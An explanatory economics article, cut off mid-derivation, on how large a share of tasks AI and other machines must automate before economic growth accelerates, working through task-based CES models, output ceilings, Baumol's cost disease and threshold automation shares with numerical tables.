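# What share of tasks must be automated before economic growth accelerates?

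## What do "share of tasks" and "accelerating growth" mean?

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines. Economists who study its effect on growth usually divide production into tasks, such as threshing grain, spot-welding a car body, or checking an invoice, and ask what happens to total output as machines take over more of them. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the latest form of automation, and it can do tasks that until recently only people could do.

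Past automation, including tractors, assembly robots and computers, did not make growth speed up. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, charts US income per person since 1870. Apart from the Depression and the rebound around the Second World War, income stays close to a line that rises 2 percent a year.

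Economists disagree about whether AI will accelerate growth, and about how much work it would have to take over first. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will not accelerate until machines do the vast majority of the tasks that now hold output back. But models driven by the growth of AI computing power can show output growing by more than 10 percent a year with well under half of today's work automated. The gap exists partly because the two groups of modellers disagree about how economies work, and partly because they calculate the share of tasks from different totals and "acceleration" can mean anything from a few extra percentage points of growth to a doubling of output every three years.

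### The task model

Most of this literature models production as many tasks, each assigned to some type of worker or machine. *Tasks at Work* (2026) gives the example of assembly, which can be done by craft workers, low-skill workers, people working with computerised equipment, or robots. Over time, technology changes who or what does each task.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, write the choice down in about the simplest way possible. The amount of task *i* that gets done is

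$$Y_i = \psi_{ki}K_i + \psi_{\ell i}L_i$$

where K is the capital (machines, software, computers) assigned to the task, L is the labour, and the two ψ terms give the productivity of each at that task. The plus sign means that within one task a machine can fully replace a person. A firm therefore compares costs. With r for the rental price of capital and w for the wage, it uses capital whenever

$$\frac{\psi_{ki}}{r} \ge \frac{\psi_{\ell i}}{w}$$

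or, in words, whenever a dollar spent on machines buys at least as much of the task as a dollar spent on people.

The share of tasks automated, written β, depends on prices as well as on engineering. Suppose a machine fills 1,000 bottles a day and rents for $200 a day, or 20 cents a bottle, while a worker fills 300 bottles a day for $90, or 30 cents a bottle. A firm would use the machine. If the rent were $400, the machine would cost 40 cents a bottle and the firm would use the worker, although the machine is more than three times as fast. Rising wages can therefore lead firms to automate a task without any new invention. People do the remaining labour tasks, whose share is 1 − β.

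Jones and Tonetti keep the list of tasks fixed, which is a real simplification. *Tasks at Work* treats automation and the creation of new tasks for people as the two main things technology does. Jones and Tonetti treat a new method as a new procedure for an old task. For example, tilling the soil is one task whether a farmer does it by hand, with an ox and plough or with a GPS-guided tractor. They concede that some tasks, such as repairing a computer, did not always exist. On a fixed list, β can only rise as machines take over more tasks. If new human tasks keep appearing, β could stay the same or fall while machines continue to take over old ones.

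### How tasks combine: σ and ρ

Filling bottles is no use without caps. How much a shortage of one task hurts depends on the elasticity of substitution across tasks, σ, which measures how easily more of one makes up for less of another. More exactly, if the price of one task rises by 1 percent relative to another, buyers cut the quantity they use of it, relative to the other, by σ percent. The standard formula holds σ constant, hence its name, constant elasticity of substitution or CES:

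$$Y = \left(\int_0^1 Y_i^{\,\rho}\,di\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

The integral is a sum over a very long list of tasks, with the length of the list scaled to one. Some papers report σ and others report ρ, but either can be calculated from the other.

If one task is making left shoes and the other is making right shoes, σ is zero. A factory that makes 100 of each has 100 pairs, and if it doubles only its output of left shoes, it still has 100 pairs. At the other extreme, σ is infinite (ρ = 1) when two factories make shoes that customers cannot tell apart, because only the total matters. Economists call tasks complements when σ is below 1, or equivalently when ρ is below 0. Each task is then essential, and no amount of the others can fully replace it.

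For two equally important tasks the formula becomes Y = (½A^ρ + ½B^ρ)^(1/ρ). Starting from one unit of each, output changes as follows when A grows and B stays put (own arithmetic):

| σ | ρ | Output when A doubles | Output when A is unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (left and right shoes) | −∞ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | −2.33 | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| 0.61 | −0.65 | 1.36 | 2.90 |
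| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | no limit |

Apart from the shoes, the values in the "doubles" column vary little, while those in the last column vary widely. The exact value of σ therefore matters little for modest improvements in machines but a great deal for enormous ones. This is awkward for the argument about AI, which concerns enormous improvements.

Two of these rows come from actual models. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. *GATE* (2025), the research group Epoch AI's simulation linking AI investment to economic output, uses a default ρ of −0.65. Since σ = 1/(1 − ρ), this gives σ = 1/1.65, or about 0.61. Users can set ρ anywhere from −5 to −0.2, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.17 to 0.83.

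A value of σ or ρ must also be stated along with what it connects. In GATE it connects *labour* tasks only, and ordinary machines and buildings enter at a separate step. Epoch AI gives an example with ρ = −0.5, in which labour is spread evenly over all tasks and making it unlimited on a third of them multiplies output by 2.25. Strictly, this is the increase in the bundle of labour tasks. That bundle has an exponent of 0.65 in GATE's default production function, so total output would be multiplied by only about 1.7 until the economy had built more ordinary capital (own arithmetic). *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) defines ρ by the same formula but uses it to connect capital as a whole with labour as a whole. A value from one model therefore cannot be used in another without adjustment.

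### What counts as acceleration

The literature has one agreed threshold, and it is very high. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, call growth explosive when world output in a year exceeds 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. They take the 30 percent figure from earlier work by Tom Davidson. They compare output with its previous peak to exclude quick recoveries from a crash.

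Plenty of lower growth rates would still be extraordinary, so two round numbers, 5 and 10 percent, are useful on the way up. They have no special standing. Compound growth shows how far apart the marks are (own arithmetic):

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 25 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (US trend) | 35 | 1.6 |
| 5% | 14 | 3.4 |
| 10% | 7 | 11 |
| 30% | 2.6 | about 700 |

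The US trend measures growth in income per person, whereas the threshold for explosive growth applies to total world output. If population grows 1 percent a year, 2 percent growth per person is about 3 percent growth in total. That difference matters when judging whether growth has reached 5 percent, but it is negligible at 30 percent.

Growth can also rise above a threshold for years and then fall back. *Understanding AI and Productivity* (Syverson 2026) reports that US output per hour worked grew about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s, roughly half its pace during the boom of 1995–2004.

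The task model easily produces bursts of this kind. Jones and Tonetti work through a case in which machines of unlimited productivity take over cognitive tasks that account for a third of national income, while nothing else changes. With σ at 0.3, output ends up a little under a fifth higher. If the change took ten years, growth would run at a little under 4 percent a year and then return to 2 percent. If it took three years, growth would run at about 8 percent a year, well above 5 percent, before also falling back (own arithmetic). The economy ends up equally rich either way. A forecast of "growth above 5 percent" therefore needs to specify how long that growth lasts.

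Growth stays high only if something keeps driving it, such as machines taking over more tasks every year, or taking over the last of them so that no human task holds output back. Jones and Tonetti show that if neither happens and people keep 5 percent of tasks forever, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. On that view, even an acceleration that lasted for decades would be temporary. Erdil and Besiroglu's definition is more lenient, because a single year above the threshold satisfies it. One of their three routes to explosive growth is a wave of rapid automation, which they accept may bring only a temporary surge.

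### Three ways to count the share

Jones and Tonetti estimate, with the help of an AI research tool, that machines did 33 percent of the tasks in the US private business sector in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Their list covers tasks that producers carried out in 1950 and still carry out today, including those that machines took over long ago. Each task has the same weight, so attaching a tyre counts as much as managing the factory. A plain average is correct in their model because a task's productivity terms already account for its importance.

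Most people who ask how much work AI will take over mean a share of the tasks that people do now, which starts at zero. GATE's measure is close to this. Its task list covers only labour, so a combine harvester counts as capital rather than as an automated task, and the simulation starts with just 10 percent of tasks automated (users can choose 5 to 20 percent). The 81 percent and the 10 percent are therefore shares of different totals.

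A third method counts task instances (each occasion on which somebody does a task) and weights them by the wages paid, which gives a share of the wage bill. A task that occupies three million people then counts for far more than one that occupies three thousand. This share is easier to measure because payrolls are on record, whereas nobody has ever observed "the number of tasks". Jones and Tonetti switch to shares of cost when they estimate what automating software or cognitive work would add to output.

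Converting between all tasks and today's tasks takes one line. If machines already do a share β₀ of all tasks and then take over a share s of what people do today, the new total is

$$\beta = \beta_0 + (1-\beta_0)\,s$$

With β₀ at 81 percent, automating half of today's labour tasks gives 0.81 + 0.19 × 0.5, or 90.5 percent. The table adds GATE's scale, on the assumption that the 90 percent of tasks it leaves to people at the start are the ones people do today (own arithmetic):

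| Share of today's labour tasks automated | Share of all tasks (from 81%) | Share on GATE's scale (from 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.9% | 19% |
| 25% | 85.8% | 32.5% |
| 50% | 90.5% | 55% |
| 75% | 95.3% | 77.5% |
| 90% | 98.1% | 91% |

"Growth picks up at 90 percent" and "growth picks up at 50 percent" can thus describe nearly the same event. The conversion also works for past automation. Between 1950 and 2023 the tasks left to people fell from 67 percent of the list to 19 percent, so machines took over about 72 percent of what people were doing in 1950 (own arithmetic). Growth stayed near 2 percent, although an economist in 1950 who had known that figure in advance might well have predicted explosive growth.

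The pace of automation is easier to compare across models than the share. Jones and Tonetti define the automation rate, x, as the fraction of the remaining labour tasks that machines take over each year:

$$x = \frac{d\beta/dt}{1-\beta}$$

If people still do 19 of 100 tasks and machines take over 0.38 of a task in a year, the automated share of all tasks rises by 0.38 percentage points, and the automated share of today's labour tasks rises by 2 points. Either way, x is 2 percent, because 0.38 out of 19 equals 2 out of 100. Switching between the two totals scales the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so x doesn't change. The fall from 67 to 19 tasks done by people over 73 years means x averaged 1.7 percent a year, which is the average Jones and Tonetti report for private business.

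The cancellation depends on equal weights. Jones and Tonetti assume that the next tasks to be automated employ, on average, at least as much labour as the typical task people still do. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, which holds that tasks that are hard for people, such as long calculations, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. People are slow at these hard tasks, so employers need a lot of labour for them. If 2 percent of the remaining tasks are automated in a year and each carries one and a half times the average wage bill, the wage-weighted rate is 3 percent. AI may not follow this pattern, and if it starts with many tasks that have small wage bills, the wage-weighted share would lag behind the plain count.

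### What AI can do and what firms use it for

None of these counts defines "automated". In Jones and Tonetti's model, a task is automated when a machine actually does it, because a firm has found the machine cheaper. Much of the evidence on AI concerns an earlier stage, when AI may be able to do a task but firms may not yet use it. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) draws on thousands of evaluations in which workers judged how well AI handled tasks from the labour market. The study presents its results as evidence of capability, not adoption. That caution is justified because its survey gave the language models the information each task required, whereas in a real office somebody has to find that information and get it to the system.

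*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) separates four stages: exposure of a task to AI, adoption by the firm, reassignment of the task, and a change in employment. Progress can stall at any stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists factors that slow adoption even when capabilities advance quickly, including institutional and organisational frictions, the work of connecting AI to existing systems, and cost.

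GATE models capability and deployment separately. The computing power used to train AI systems determines which tasks they can do, and a separate decision sets how much computing power goes to running them on each task. AI's ability to do a task adds nothing to output until someone runs the AI on it. But in GATE an imaginary planner makes that decision, maximising the long-run welfare of a typical household and facing few of the obstacles on the safety report's list, so deployment probably follows capability more closely than it would in real firms.

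The share of tasks AI can do may be much larger than the share it actually does. Suppose AI could do 60 percent of today's labour tasks and firms used it for a quarter of those. Machines would then do 15 percent of what people do now, and the automated share of all tasks would rise from 81 percent to just under 84 (own arithmetic). Only the 15 percent enters the production formula and can change the growth rate.

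## Why can an economy automate most of its tasks and still grow slowly?

Automating one task, however well, does little to speed up the related tasks that people still do. Jones points out that computers invert matrices (a laborious piece of algebra) very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. People have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive.

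The CES formula quantifies this observation as an output ceiling, the most an economy can produce if machines do unlimited amounts of the automated tasks while a fixed number of people do the rest.

### The output ceiling

In an economy with no machines, L workers spread themselves evenly over the task list, and each produces one unit of their task. Because the list has a length of one, they produce L units of every task, and total output is also L.

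Now let machines take over a share β of the tasks. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, spread capital K evenly over the automated tasks and labour evenly over the others. Each automated task then gets K/β units and each labour task gets L/(1 − β):

$$Y = \left(\beta\left(\frac{K}{\beta}\right)^{\rho} + (1-\beta)\left(\frac{L}{1-\beta}\right)^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

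Next, make K unlimited. With σ below 1 the exponent ρ is negative, and a huge number raised to a negative power is almost zero (with ρ at −1, a million becomes a millionth). The machine term disappears, which means that the automated tasks no longer limit output:

$$Y = \left((1-\beta)\left(\frac{L}{1-\beta}\right)^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho} = (1-\beta)^{1/\rho}\times\frac{L}{1-\beta}$$

Since 1/ρ equals −σ/(1 − σ), output relative to the all-labour economy is

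$$\frac{Y}{L} = \left(\frac{1}{1-\beta}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}\times\frac{1}{1-\beta} = \left(\frac{1}{1-\beta}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

In the product in the middle, the factor with the exponent σ/(1 − σ) is the gain from having fewer tasks that can hold up the rest, and the factor 1/(1 − β) is the gain from workers changing tasks. If machines do 90 percent of the tasks, the whole workforce moves to the other 10 percent, and each of those tasks has ten times as many workers as before. If the freed workers stay idle or cannot learn the remaining tasks, the second factor drops out and the ceiling is only (1/(1 − β))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

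Output at the ceiling, as a multiple of output in the all-labour economy (own arithmetic):

| Share of all tasks automated (β) | σ = 0.3, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers do not | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.5, workers do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 | 1.3 | 4 | 2 |
| 90% | 27 | 2.7 | 100 | 10 |
| 95% | 72 | 3.6 | 400 | 20 |
| 99% | 720 | 7.2 | 10,000 | 100 |

Much of the gain comes from automating the last tasks. With σ at 0.3 and workers who move to the remaining tasks, automating the first 90 percent of tasks multiplies the ceiling on output by 27, and automating the next 9 percent multiplies it by 27 again. The gain depends on the proportion by which the number of tasks left to people shrinks, and going from 100 tasks to 10 is the same proportional cut as going from 10 to 1. An economy can therefore automate half its tasks, even with perfect machines, without tripling its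 output. For the same reason, we don't need to know how many tasks machines already do. Halving the number of tasks that people do today raises the ceiling 2.7-fold whether machines already do 10 percent of all tasks or 81 percent.

Whether workers move to the tasks that machines have not taken matters more as automation proceeds. The formula Jones and Tonetti use to account for past growth lets workers move, but the one they use for a future in which people keep 5 percent of tasks forever does not. It puts the gain at 20^(σ/(1 − σ)), which is 3.6-fold at their σ of 0.3. If everyone who used to do the other 95 percent of tasks moved to the remaining 5 percent, the gain would be 72-fold. Their full simulations do let workers move, so the 3.6-fold figure is best taken as an illustration.

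Workers do move to other occupations, but slowly. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model people who lose management, professional, sales or office work and must search for jobs in other occupations, where their search is less effective. In the most extreme of their three scenarios, nearly one in five of these cognitive workers is unemployed in 2030. The ceiling for workers who stay put is probably the better guide to the first few years of rapid automation, but in the long run the ceiling for those who move is more useful.

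### Why growth fades

Both ceilings are levels of output, and neither formula includes time. Once machines are good enough to bring output close to the ceiling, improving them further adds almost no output. Without new automation, growth in output per person then falls to the rate at which people get better at their remaining tasks.

People improve slowly at the tasks they do, by an assumed 0.5 percent a year in Jones and Tonetti's work. They chose this figure partly by introspection, reasoning that a college graduate today would probably be only a little better than one in 1950 at inverting matrices or writing essays without a computer. At that rate, output per person takes about 140 years to double (own arithmetic).

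The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives a simple example of how an economy approaches the ceiling. The economy has two sectors, writing think-pieces and constructing buildings, and AI speeds up only the writing. The essay suggests that making writing 100 times faster might only double the size of the economy. The CES formula gives almost the same result, a 1.98-fold increase, if the two sectors are equally important, σ is 0.5, and no writers move into construction.

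If writers can become builders, output rises 3.3-fold. Suppose that they can, and that AI makes writers ten times faster every decade (own arithmetic):

| Years | Writing speed | Total output | Growth per year over the decade | Construction's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | – | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 2.31 | 8.7% | 76% |
| 20 | 100 | 3.31 | 3.7% | 91% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 3.76 | 1.3% | 97% |
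| 40 | 10,000 | 3.92 | 0.4% | 99% |

Growth falls from 8.7 percent a year to 0.4 percent, even though the technology keeps improving as fast as before, because output is approaching its ceiling of 4. This is the ceiling in the earlier table for an economy where half the tasks are automated, σ is 0.5, and workers move to the tasks that aren't automated.

The last column shows what economists call Baumol's cost disease. William Baumol observed in the 1960s that sectors with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy, while those with slow growth expand. In the example, think-pieces become so cheap that total spending on them falls, although the economy produces about 200 times as many. Builders have to earn as much as writers or they would leave, so a building costs more and more relative to a think-piece. An economy's growth rate is the average of its sectors' growth rates,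 weighted by spending, and the fastest-growing sector here ends up with a weight of 1 percent.

"Disease" is a slightly misleading word, because nobody is worse off. Builders are as productive as before, and because most of the writers now work in construction, the economy puts up nearly twice as many buildings. The Gradient describes the same pattern over the past several decades. Manufacturing and farming became much more productive, and televisions and food became relatively cheap. Healthcare and education, which depend heavily on labour, became relatively expensive and took a larger share of income.

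Aghion and colleagues apply the idea to automation. The share of income that goes to machines rises when machines take over more tasks and falls when the things they make become cheap. These two effects can cancel out. In one of their examples, no task is automated at the start, and machines then take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. The machines' share of income rises from zero and levels off at around a third. Workers still earn about two-thirds of all income when almost every task is automated, because the few tasks they still do are essential and expensive. Output meanwhile grows at a steady rate. An economy can thus be almost fully automated and still grow at an ordinary pace, held back by what Aghion and colleagues call "what is essential and yet hard to improve". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives this as its reason for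 making full automation the condition for explosive growth.

Jones and Tonetti estimate how much slower growth would have been if automation had stopped in 1950. In their counterfactual, machines keep improving at their actual pace but take on no new tasks. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that added capital and labour do not explain, would have been at least 87 percent lower between 1950 and 2023. Spending would have shifted from machines to the tasks people still did, and capital's share of income would have fallen to almost zero, compared with an actual 42 percent in 2023.

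The direction of this result is more believable than the 87 percent figure. With σ at 0.1 instead of 0.3, the minimum loss is 57 percent. That figure also depends on the history of automation that Jones and Tonetti obtained from ChatGPT. If machines took over tasks half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improved falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The method then can't show that freezing automation would have reduced growth much.

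### Unlimited software and unlimited thinking

Jones and Tonetti also calculate a ceiling on how much GDP could rise if machines suddenly did some group of tasks with unlimited productivity. They base this ceiling on shares of income instead of counts of tasks.

In a competitive economy, a group's share of income equals its share of the sum inside the CES formula. Making the group's output unlimited removes its part of that sum. If the group earned a share s of income, then 1 − s of the sum is left, and raising this to the power 1/ρ gives

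$$\frac{\text{new GDP}}{\text{old GDP}} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

This is the ceiling for workers who do not move, with the income share s in place of the task share β. Jones and Tonetti apply it to software, which makes up about 2 percent of US GDP, and to cognitive tasks, meaning anything a remote worker could do with a computer. Labour receives about two-thirds of GDP, and they suppose that half of this pays for cognitive tasks, so s is one-third. The table adds a case in which s is one-half (own arithmetic, from their formula):

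| σ | Software (s = 2%) | Cognitive tasks (s = one-third) | Cognitive tasks (s = one-half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.38 | 8.00 |

Unlimited software would raise income only slightly. At σ = 0.5, the gain roughly equals software's share of income, and Jones told a Stanford audience in May 2026 that infinite software would make us "just 2% richer". At the σ of 0.3 that he and Tonetti prefer, the gain would be less than 1 percent.

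The gain from automating cognitive tasks depends heavily on σ. The gain of just under a fifth mentioned earlier assumes a σ of 0.3 (the formula gives 19 percent, though Jones and Tonetti print 18). At 0.5, GDP rises by half, and at 0.75 it more than triples. An essay by Jones that Conversable Economist summarises also reports a gain of 19 percent, but from automating cognitive labour worth half of all inputs. The match is a coincidence. The essay's figure fits a σ of 0.2, the value that Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) gives when describing the model. At 0.3, automating half of all inputs would raise GDP by 35 percent.

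All these figures hold the output of the other tasks fixed. Jones and Tonetti derive the formula "assuming no other changes", and this assumption strongly affects the results. It means that when machines take over all cognitive tasks, the people who used to do them stop working, and none retrain as nurses or electricians.

Suppose instead that all the cognitive workers move to the tasks that people still perform. They earn half of all wages in this example, so the labour on those tasks doubles. GDP then rises by 48 percent rather than 19 at σ = 0.3, and by 100 percent rather than 50 at σ = 0.5. If the economy also doubled the machines it uses for everything other than cognitive work, GDP would be 2.4 times as high at σ = 0.3 and three times as high at σ = 0.5 (own arithmetic). These figures are generous because they assume that an accountant can wire a house as well as an electrician. Still,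 they show that the original gains of 19 and 50 percent are low estimates of what unlimited machine thinking could eventually do, although they are high estimates for any real AI, because its productivity would be finite.

Jones's remark in the same talk that making 17 of 20 links infinitely strong "can have modest effects" depends on the same assumption. With 20 equal links and σ at 0.3, output rises 2.3-fold if the other three links stay as they are. If those three are human tasks and the workers from the other 17 move to them, output rises 15-fold (own arithmetic).

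### Can the economy escape the ceiling?

The ceiling applies to a fixed set of human tasks, and some critics expect that set to shrink quickly. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that in Jones and Tonetti's model new ideas improve productivity across all tasks in a set pattern. He argues that inventors would actually have strong incentives to work on the bottlenecks. Baumol's cost disease supports his argument. By year 40 of the writing example, construction takes 99 percent of spending, so anyone who could automate it would make a fortune. Coey also suggests treating AI systems as digital workers, whose number can grow through investment much faster than the human workforce. He hasn't built a model with these features, and concedes that this would be much harder than suggesting them. Healthcare and education have also remained hard to make more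 productive despite their growing share of income, so high rewards do not guarantee a solution.

Bayesian Investor accepts the logic of bottlenecks but doubts that people will be the bottleneck for much longer. He expects robots to do general-purpose labour as well as a typical person by around 2030, leaving limits such as energy. A shortage of energy can hold back production just as a shortage of electricians can, but the limit on output would then rise with the energy supply instead of with human skill. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, while Jones's fastest scenario has 13 percent. Almost all of that disagreement is about when capable robots will arrive.

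Even under a fixed ceiling, a one-off gain produces a burst of growth if it arrives quickly. In the first decade of the writing example, growth is 8.7 percent a year. The ceiling limits the total growth that a given set of automated tasks can deliver, while the speed of that growth depends on the pace of automation.

Korinek, Jones and their colleagues get a burst of growth from a model with bottlenecks. They set σ at 0.5 and let AI affect only cognitive work. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP is then 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI, and growth has reached 15 percent a year. Faster research contributes very little to this, so nearly all of it is a one-time rise in the level of GDP, spread over a few years.

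Their scenario stops in 2030, but the ceiling suggests roughly how long such growth could last. If cognitive tasks are worth a third of GDP and every displaced worker finds other work, unlimited automated cognitive work doubles GDP at σ = 0.5. An economy already 32 percent richer than it would be without AI, and growing at 15 percent a year instead of 2 percent, would reach that limit in about three and a half years. If it also doubled the machines used for other tasks, it would have about seven years (own arithmetic). For growth to stay that high into the 2040s, machines would have to take over physical work too.

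## At what share does growth pick up for a given pace of automation?

Every task that machines take over raises the ceiling on output. An economy close to its ceiling can therefore keep growing for as long as automation continues, and one step of calculus gives its growth rate.

### From the ceiling to a growth rate

Suppose people get better at their tasks by g₀ a year. If workers move to whatever tasks remain, output per worker at the ceiling is

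$$y = A\left(\frac{1}{1-\beta}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

where A is people's skill at their tasks, which grows at g₀. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

$$\ln y = \ln A - \frac{1}{1-\sigma}\ln(1-\beta)$$

A variable's growth rate is the yearly change in its logarithm. The first term contributes g₀. In the second, −ln(1 − β) rises by (dβ/dt)/(1 − β) a year, which is the automation rate x. Growth is therefore

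$$g = g_0 + \frac{x}{1-\sigma}$$

Jones and Tonetti compare this sum with the economy's initial growth rate to judge whether growth will eventually explode. With g₀ at 0.5 percent, x at 1.7 percent and σ at 0.3, the sum is 0.5 + 1.43 × 1.7, or 2.9 percent a year, about equal to the 3 percent they use for initial output growth.

The share β affects growth only through x. Output per worker grows 2.9 percent a year whether machines do 50 percent or 99 percent of all tasks, as long as they take over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year. On a list of 100 tasks, that is 0.85 of a task a year when people still do 50, and 0.017 of a task when people do only one. At 1.7 percent a year, the economy would need 230 years to get from 50 percent to 99 percent, and growth would not change along the way (own arithmetic).

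Most of this growth comes from workers changing tasks. The term x/(1 − σ) equals x + σx/(1 − σ). The first part is the gain from putting more workers on each remaining task, and the second is the gain from having fewer tasks that can hold up the rest. At σ = 0.3, these are 1.7 and 0.7 percentage points.

Turning the formula round gives the automation rate that a given growth rate requires (own arithmetic, with g₀ at 0.5 percent):

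| Growth per worker | x needed at σ = 0.3 | x needed at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 6.7% | 4.8% |
| 30% | 21% | 15% |

At σ = 0.3, growth of 10 percent requires about four times the average US automation rate since 1950, and growth of 30 percent requires about twelve times. So there is no share at which growth must pick up, because β can pass any level without growth accelerating if machines take over a steady fraction of the remaining tasks each year.

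### The threshold share

If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, the number they take over falls over time. Suppose instead that they take over a fixed number each year, say one out of an original 100. That one task is 2 percent of the remaining tasks when people still do 50, 10 percent when they do ten, and half when they do two. Growth rises as this percentage rises. At σ = 0.5, output per worker would grow 4.5 percent a year with half the tasks automated and 20.5 percent with nine-tenths automated.

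Now a threshold does exist. Replace x in the growth formula by (dβ/dt)/(1 − β), set growth equal to a target g\*, and solve for β:

$$\beta^* = 1 - \frac{d\beta/dt}{(1-\sigma)(g^*-g_0)}$$

If σ = 0.5 and one percentage point of tasks is automated each year, growth reaches 30 percent when the fraction of tasks not yet automated falls to 0.01/(0.5 × 0.295), or 0.068. Machines then do 93 percent of tasks. The table gives the threshold share for other cases, also with g₀ at 0.5 percent (own arithmetic). "At once" means that growth exceeds the target from the first year, whatever the share.

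| Points automated per year | 5% growth, σ = 0.3 | 5% growth, σ = 0.5 | 10% growth, σ = 0.3 | 10% growth, σ = 0.5 | 30% growth, σ = 0.3 | 30% growth, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 56% | 85% | 79% | 95% | 93% |
| 2 | 37% | 11% | 70% | 58% | 90% | 86% |
| 5 | at once | at once | 25% | at once | 76% | 66% |
| 10 | at once | at once | at once | at once | 52% | 32% |

Jones's view that growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links fits the top row well, but not the bottom row, where growth passes 30 percent with a third to a half of tasks automated. The elasticity σ also matters more when automation is fast. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 lowers the share of tasks at which growth passes 30 percent by only two percentage points in the top row, but by nearly twenty in the bottom row.

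The pace and the share must be measured against the same set of tasks. If that set is the tasks people do today, the third row means that machines take over five of every hundred such tasks each year, and at σ = 0.3 growth reaches 30 percent when they have taken over 76 of every hundred. If machines already do 81 percent of all tasks, this is the same as automating just under one percentage point of all tasks a year and reaching 30 percent growth when 95 percent of all tasks are automated.

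There is another way to read the table, and I'd argue it is more useful than the shares themselves.

 Divide the tasks left at the threshold by the number automated each year, and the result is the time remaining until machines do everything:

$$\frac{1-\beta^*}{d\beta/dt} = \frac{1}{(1-\sigma)(g^*-g_0)}$$

For a given σ, growth reaches a given rate the same number of years before full automation, whatever the pace. At σ = 0.5, growth reaches 30 percent a little under seven years before the last task is automated, whether machines take over one percentage point of tasks a year or ten. At σ = 0.3, it does so just under five years before. Growth of 10 percent arrives 15 to 21 years before full automation, and growth of 5 percent 32 to 44 years before (own arithmetic). The threshold share is lower when automation is faster because more tasks are left to automate in the last seven years.

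These results assume that automation continues at the same pace until every task is automated. Jones and Tonetti list work that people may keep doing for decades, such as running a kindergarten classroom or helping an elderly patient with dementia through the night. If such work makes up 5 percent of tasks and is never automated, growth in an economy that automates one percentage point of tasks a year at σ = 0.3 would peak at 29 percent, just below the 30 percent mark, and then slow towards 0.5 percent.

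Two of the table's simplifications affect some columns more than others. First, the formula gives continuous rates, and a continuous rate of 30 percent compounds to 35 percent over a year. Using an annual rate of 30 percent instead would lower the last two columns by about one point in the top row and by seven to ten points in the bottom row. Second, the table uses the same g₀ for both values of σ, although σ = 0.5 fits the past less well. At that value, past automation alone should have produced more growth than the US had, and Jones and Tonetti's estimate for the combined contribution of human improvement and other productivity drops to −0.9 percent a year at most. Using −0.9 percent as g₀ would raise the top-row threshold for 5 percent growth from 56 to 66 percent but would barely move the threshold for 30 percent growth (own arithmetic).

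### Steady growth on the way to full automation

In Aghion and colleagues' example of steady growth, the automation rate is constant, neither people nor machines get better at their tasks, and households invest a fixed share of output. Automation makes labour's contribution to the production formula grow by 2 percent a year, which requires an automation rate of 1 percent at σ = 0.5 (own arithmetic). GDP growth settles at 2 percent a year, while β approaches 100 percent without reaching it.

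The growth formula still holds in the long run even though machines in this economy are limited. The CES formula implies that output per worker equals its ceiling multiplied by s^(σ/(1 − σ)), where s is labour's share of income. With σ at 0.5 and labour earning two-thirds of income, output per worker is two-thirds of the ceiling. As long as labour's share stays at two-thirds, output per worker and the ceiling grow at the same rate.

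Investment keeps labour's share constant. Suppose households invest 21 percent of output and 5 percent of machines wear out each year. With growth at 2 percent, machines end up worth three years of output, because 0.21/(0.02 + 0.05) = 3. Raising this ratio of machines to output to the power ρ gives capital's long-run share, which is one-third when ρ is −1 (own arithmetic).

Faster automation needs more machines. Aghion and colleagues point out that automation spreads the existing machines over more tasks and concentrates workers on fewer. Automating another task raises output only if each automated task has more machines than each human task has workers, measured in units that do the same amount of work. This condition gets harder to meet as the automated share, β, rises. Going from 50 to 99 percent automation puts 50 times as many workers on each human task.

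They also note that if the automation rate is too high relative to investment, capital's share rises to 100 percent and growth depends on how fast the economy can build machines rather than on the formula. In their setup, a machine's annual output is worth at most what the machine cost, so with the investment and wear just given, long-run growth cannot exceed 21 − 5 = 16 percent a year, however fast automation proceeds (own arithmetic). Growth of 30 percent would require more productive machines or much more investment.

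Steady growth is one of several possible paths. In a second simulation, Aghion and colleagues let general technology improve by 2 percent a year and choose the pace of automation so that capital's share never changes. GDP growth then speeds up, and at an increasing rate. Growth in this case equals

$$g_Y = g_A + \beta\, g_K$$

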